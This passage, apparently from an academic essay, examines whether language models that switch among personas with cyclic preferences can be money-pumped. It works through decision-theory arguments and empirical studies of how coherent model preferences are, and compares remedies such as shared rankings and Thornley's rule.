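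A philosophical reason against it comes from Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, who holds that requirements of rationality apply to an agent at a moment and not to an agent over time. On this view, your options are only the decisions you can make now. Your later self's decisions aren't among them, so it makes no sense to call a whole sequence of choices irrational. Each persona in a lap made the best decision available to it, and there is nothing left to criticise. (Hedden's chapter "Incoherence Without Exploitability" sounds as though it would apply here too, but it concerns degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability, not cyclic preferences.)

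Two friends who disagree about a horse race may each pay a bookmaker a small fee to bet against the other. Together they are certain to lose money, but that is no reason for them to agree about the horse. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* allows that a single person so fragmented over time that they have no lasting concerns may be unable to avoid inconsistent choices.

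These points defend the personas against a charge of irrationality, but the model's owner can still lose money. Thornley distinguishes between two conclusions that people draw from money pumps. One is that rationality requires an agent to satisfy some axiom, and the other is that advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. Hedden's view bears on the first. Developers may still change a model that loses money, even if each of its choices was rational.

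Making the mixture act as one consistent agent can mean giving up other desirable properties. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) shows this for groups of people who share a stream of consumption over time but differ in patience. If a collective utility function respects every unanimous preference and doesn't simply follow one member, it must be inconsistent over time. Voting rules with the same two properties produce cycles unless the available options are severely restricted.

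In their example, Constantine values a reward half as much for each day he has to wait, and Patience values it 0.8 times as much. The two choose whatever gives them the higher total. They compare 10 units of utility now with 15 a day later, first when "now" is today and then when both rewards are a day further off:

| Choice | Total for the earlier reward | Total for the later reward |
|---|---|---|
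| 10 today or 15 tomorrow | 10 + 10 = 20 | 15(0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 |
| 10 tomorrow or 15 the day after | 10(0.5 + 0.8) = 13 | 15(0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35 |

So today they would pay a little to swap 10 tomorrow for 15 the day after. Tomorrow they will pay to swap back, even though Constantine prefers the earlier reward throughout and Patience the later one.

The reversal happens because the couple reset their preferences to equal weight each day. In today's plan, Patience's preferences about tomorrow count for more than Constantine's, in a ratio of 0.8 to 0.5. If they kept those weights tomorrow, they would stick to the plan. A model that returns to its original persona mixture before each choice resets its weights in a similar way.

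Jackson and Yariv suggest that one person may also behave like a group of "personalities", which makes it natural to apply their result to a model's personas. If the personas differ in patience, a collective utility function that treats every day alike must either override a unanimous preference or follow one persona.

Their result doesn't rule out a compromise in the three-persona example, where timing doesn't matter. If each persona assigns 2, 1 and 0 units to its items, from best to worst, every item totals 3. An agent that maximised the total would be indifferent between the items, so it would refuse every paid swap.

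It makes sense, then, to treat the mixture as one agent when its personas can coordinate, as they can within an episode that keeps a record of earlier choices. Across episodes with no shared record, it is more like a group of people who spend from the same account without talking to each other.

### Why the personas may not reform themselves

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists conditions under which an agent would make itself more coherent. The agent must be able to detect its incoherence, face losses large enough to matter, want to become coherent because of those losses, and be able to change its own preferences.

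Personas in separate episodes generally fail the first condition. Each has a consistent ranking and can't see what the others choose, so it has no inconsistency to detect. Even a persona that suspected the problem couldn't normally change the model's weights. It might write a note for its successors, if the software saves notes. Otherwise, pressure to become coherent has to come from developers, operators or competition.

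### Three ways to stop the losses

A developer could make one persona last through each episode, train the model until all its personas have the same ranking, or apply Thornley's rule against accepting an option worse than one already turned down.

The rule needs some adjustment for personas, because a persona that applies it using its own ranking can be left with no permitted option. Suppose a persona that ranks A over B over C swaps C for B, and then a persona that ranks C over A over B takes over. The new persona ranks both A and B below C, which the model has already given up, so the rule forbids both keeping B and swapping it for A. Thornley's proof avoids such dead ends because it assumes that the agent's strict preferences stay the same.

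A workable version counts an option as worse only if every persona considers it worse. All three personas consider having C after paying three fees worse than having C at the start. The model therefore refuses the third swap, which would return it to C, whichever persona is answering, and pays at most two fees.

Now suppose the model starts with C and trades every day for a year, receiving 30 offers a day. Its balance and item carry over from day to day. The table gives the approximate average number of fees it pays.

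| Remedy | First day | Full year, no record of past trades | Full year, with the record | One utility function across all episodes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: new persona for every offer | 20 | 7,300 | 7,300 | No |
| One persona lasts through each episode | 1 | 365 | 1 | No |
| Every persona has the ranking A-B-C | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| The model follows the adjusted rule | 2 | 730 | 2 | No |

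The last column assumes that the personas also agree about risk, because a ranking alone doesn't settle choices between gambles. The figures with a record assume that the model uses the record, but a model with no remedy doesn't use it.

With a saved record, all three remedies keep the year's losses to one or two fees, but only the shared ranking gives the model the same preferences in every episode. Under the other two, different accounts can end up with different items. Anyone who saw only one account might well conclude that the model had a single utility function.

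The rule also has a drawback that the table doesn't show. Suppose 90 percent of personas prefer A to B, and the model holds A. If one of the other 10 percent swaps A for B, the rule prevents the model from paying to swap back. The model avoids a sure loss but is left with an item that most of its personas like less.

Thornley mentions another policy, from John Wentworth, under which an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. If strict preference required every persona's agreement, the model would make no swaps in the three-persona example and would lose nothing. But it would also refuse to swap A for B even when it could then exchange B for A plus a coin.

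Giving the personas one ranking is possible, at least on a narrow set of choices. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two different levels of risk aversion, and its choices between investments closely matched both targets. A developer can do this without anyone exploiting the model first, but has to decide which preferences the model should have.

### What training and selection would favour

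The effect of training depends heavily on whether developers score single episodes or total resources. Suppose they reward a model for the coins it has left at the end of each episode, and it starts equally often with A, B and C. A persona that lasts the whole episode pays zero, one or two fees, depending on the starting item, and averages one. The average is the same for all three personas, so the reward doesn't favour any of them over the others.

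A model loses more coins when it changes personas within an episode, so this training would favour keeping the same persona or following something like Thornley's rule. It might also teach the model to refuse all trades, which would save coins without making its preferences any more coherent.

The result is different if the reward also depends on which item the model ends up with. If users want A, the A-B-C persona scores best and becomes more probable. Training would then collapse the mixture because the developers had supplied a ranking, not because a trader could exploit the model.

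Selection on total resources would penalise losses that build up between episodes. An operator who compared year-end balances would notice the 365 missing fees, and in a competitive market an agent that kept losing them might fail. Either kind of selection would favour a model with one ranking over a model that changes persona every morning. But either would equally favour saving a list of past trades, which is much cheaper than retraining. Even strong pressure to avoid losses might therefore produce one stable ranking per account, with different rankings in different accounts.

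Grace's claim still holds in a limited form. There is pressure towards coherence wherever someone can notice a loss and act on it. That is not enough for the coherence argument, whose conclusion is about the preferences of the whole agent.

### Whether scale can remove the incoherence

Goldstein thinks greater scale won't make next-word predictors ideally rational. Such a model chooses the most likely description of an action, even if another action would be more valuable. If its training text reflects several rankings, predicting that text more accurately will preserve the disagreement between them.

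Within an episode, however, better prediction should have the opposite effect, because a good predictor infers a ranking from the earlier choices and keeps choosing according to it. Larger models could therefore keep the same persona for longer, even if the mixture of personas across episodes stayed as wide. Goldstein's agent of the context, which lasts for one conversation, could then become coherent even if the agent of the model did not.

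Post-training could also give the model as a whole more consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best-known evidence on whether it has. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They sampled the answers independently and pooled them across both presentation orders. More capable models gave more decisive answers and had fewer cycles, which appeared in under 1 percent of sampled triples for the largest.

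In the conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a program that answers at random. They asked about each pair of options 20 times and fitted a utility function with bell-shaped noise. Average confidence is the average share of answers that went to the option chosen more often in each pair.

| | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% |
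| Accuracy of the fitted utilities on new pairs | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Logarithm of the chance of a cycle | −0.484 | −1.61 |

If the logarithms are to base 10, cycles occurred about 33 percent of the time for random answers and 2.5 percent for GPT-4o.

This is good evidence against language models' pooled preferences being hopelessly disordered, but it doesn't refute Goldstein's argument, which needs only one cycle. A set of 500 outcomes contains about 20.7 million triples, so if 1 percent of them were cyclic, there would still be about 207,000 cycles. But many of these would probably involve options between which the model is nearly indifferent, so a trader could charge very little for each swap.

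### Pooled coherence and coherence within an episode

A low rate of pooled cycles is weak evidence of how much a trader could take. The next table uses the three personas from the earlier example (A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B) with different probabilities. The model starts with C and receives 30 offers.

| Persona probabilities | Average confidence | Pooled cycle? | Fees if one persona lasts | Fees if every offer gets a new persona |
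|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3, 33.3, 33.3% | 67% | Yes | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| 60, 20, 20% | 73% | No | 1.4 | 18.3 |
| 85.4, 7.3, 7.3% | 90% | No | 1.8 | 11.0 |
| 98, 1, 1% | 99% | No | 2.0 | 3.6 |

The second mixture, discussed earlier, has no pooled cycle but pays almost as much as the first when every offer gets a new persona. Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy measure wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it checks only which option the majority chose, and this mixture's majorities fit the order A-B-C perfectly.

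Average confidence is more informative. A model with the third row's mixture of personas would have about the same average confidence as GPT-4o, and it would still pay about 11 fees if it redrew its persona for every offer. This isn't an estimate for GPT-4o, since noise and a bias towards the first or second option also lower average confidence. But confidence rose with capability in Mazeika and colleagues' data, which is a reason to expect stronger models to lose less at any given redraw rate. The redraw rate can't be worked out from their data, and it accounts for the whole difference between the last two columns.

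Reasoning may improve coherence as well. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models that reasoned in writing before answering satisfied the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms more often than models that didn't. The researchers tested transitivity by asking about all three pairs in a set of three options and counting how often the answers were consistent. In the tests of continuity and independence, the researchers told the models to maximise their money, so a good score on those tests partly reflects the ability to pursue an assigned goal.

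Tak and colleagues also had the models always give their most likely answer to avoid random variation, which hides minority personas completely. If written reasoning didn't change the probabilities, the mixture with probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 percent would always pass their transitivity test and the equal mixture would always fail it.

Tak and colleagues' experiments with emotion suggest that reasoning can make each persona consistent without making the personas agree. Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when prompted to act afraid, but it gambled more when prompted to act angry, even when the gamble was worth less on average than the sure payment. Yet emotional prompts and similar interventions lowered its overall score on the axioms only modestly. The researchers also conclude that reasoning makes models more sensitive to such emotional manipulation. A trader who could make a reasoning model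 switch between fear and anger might therefore find larger disagreements to exploit than in a model that answers without reasoning.

Buchanan and Foster's results are harder to attribute to written reasoning, since all twelve of their models answered with a single token. They asked each question about investments in a separate session and corrected for the order of the options. They then examined sets of three questions in which the answers to two implied an answer to the third. The share of sets with the implied answer ranged from 85.7 percent for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 100 percent for four models, including GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 rose from 99.4 percent with 8 billion parameters to 100 percent with 70 billion, and Qwen 3 from 95.7 percent with 8 billion to 98.3 percent with 14 billion. These gains are small and come from two model families, in a domain where even the small models did well.

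On another of their measures, the larger versions did worse. Adding a clearly inferior third investment should not change the relative odds of choosing the original two. On a scale where 1 means no change, Llama's score fell from 0.920 to 0.763 with size, and Qwen's from 0.644 to 0.322. But the larger versions also had stronger preferences, so the same proportional disturbance would shift their odds more and give them a lower score.

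In all three studies, coherence means answers to separate questions fit together. Mazeika and colleagues sampled each answer independently, and Buchanan and Foster isolated each question in its own session. Tak and colleagues describe separate prompts for the comparisons in each set, with no trades that depend on earlier answers. A model could do well on all these tests and still change personas during a long task, or do badly on them and still keep to one ranking within each conversation.

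Good results in separate conversations may not even carry over when the model can see its earlier choices. In Song and colleagues' experiments with gambles, models' majority choices fitted a single ranking only about half as often when the prompt showed their latest choices. This finding also comes from pooled choices, so it doesn't show how consistent each run was.
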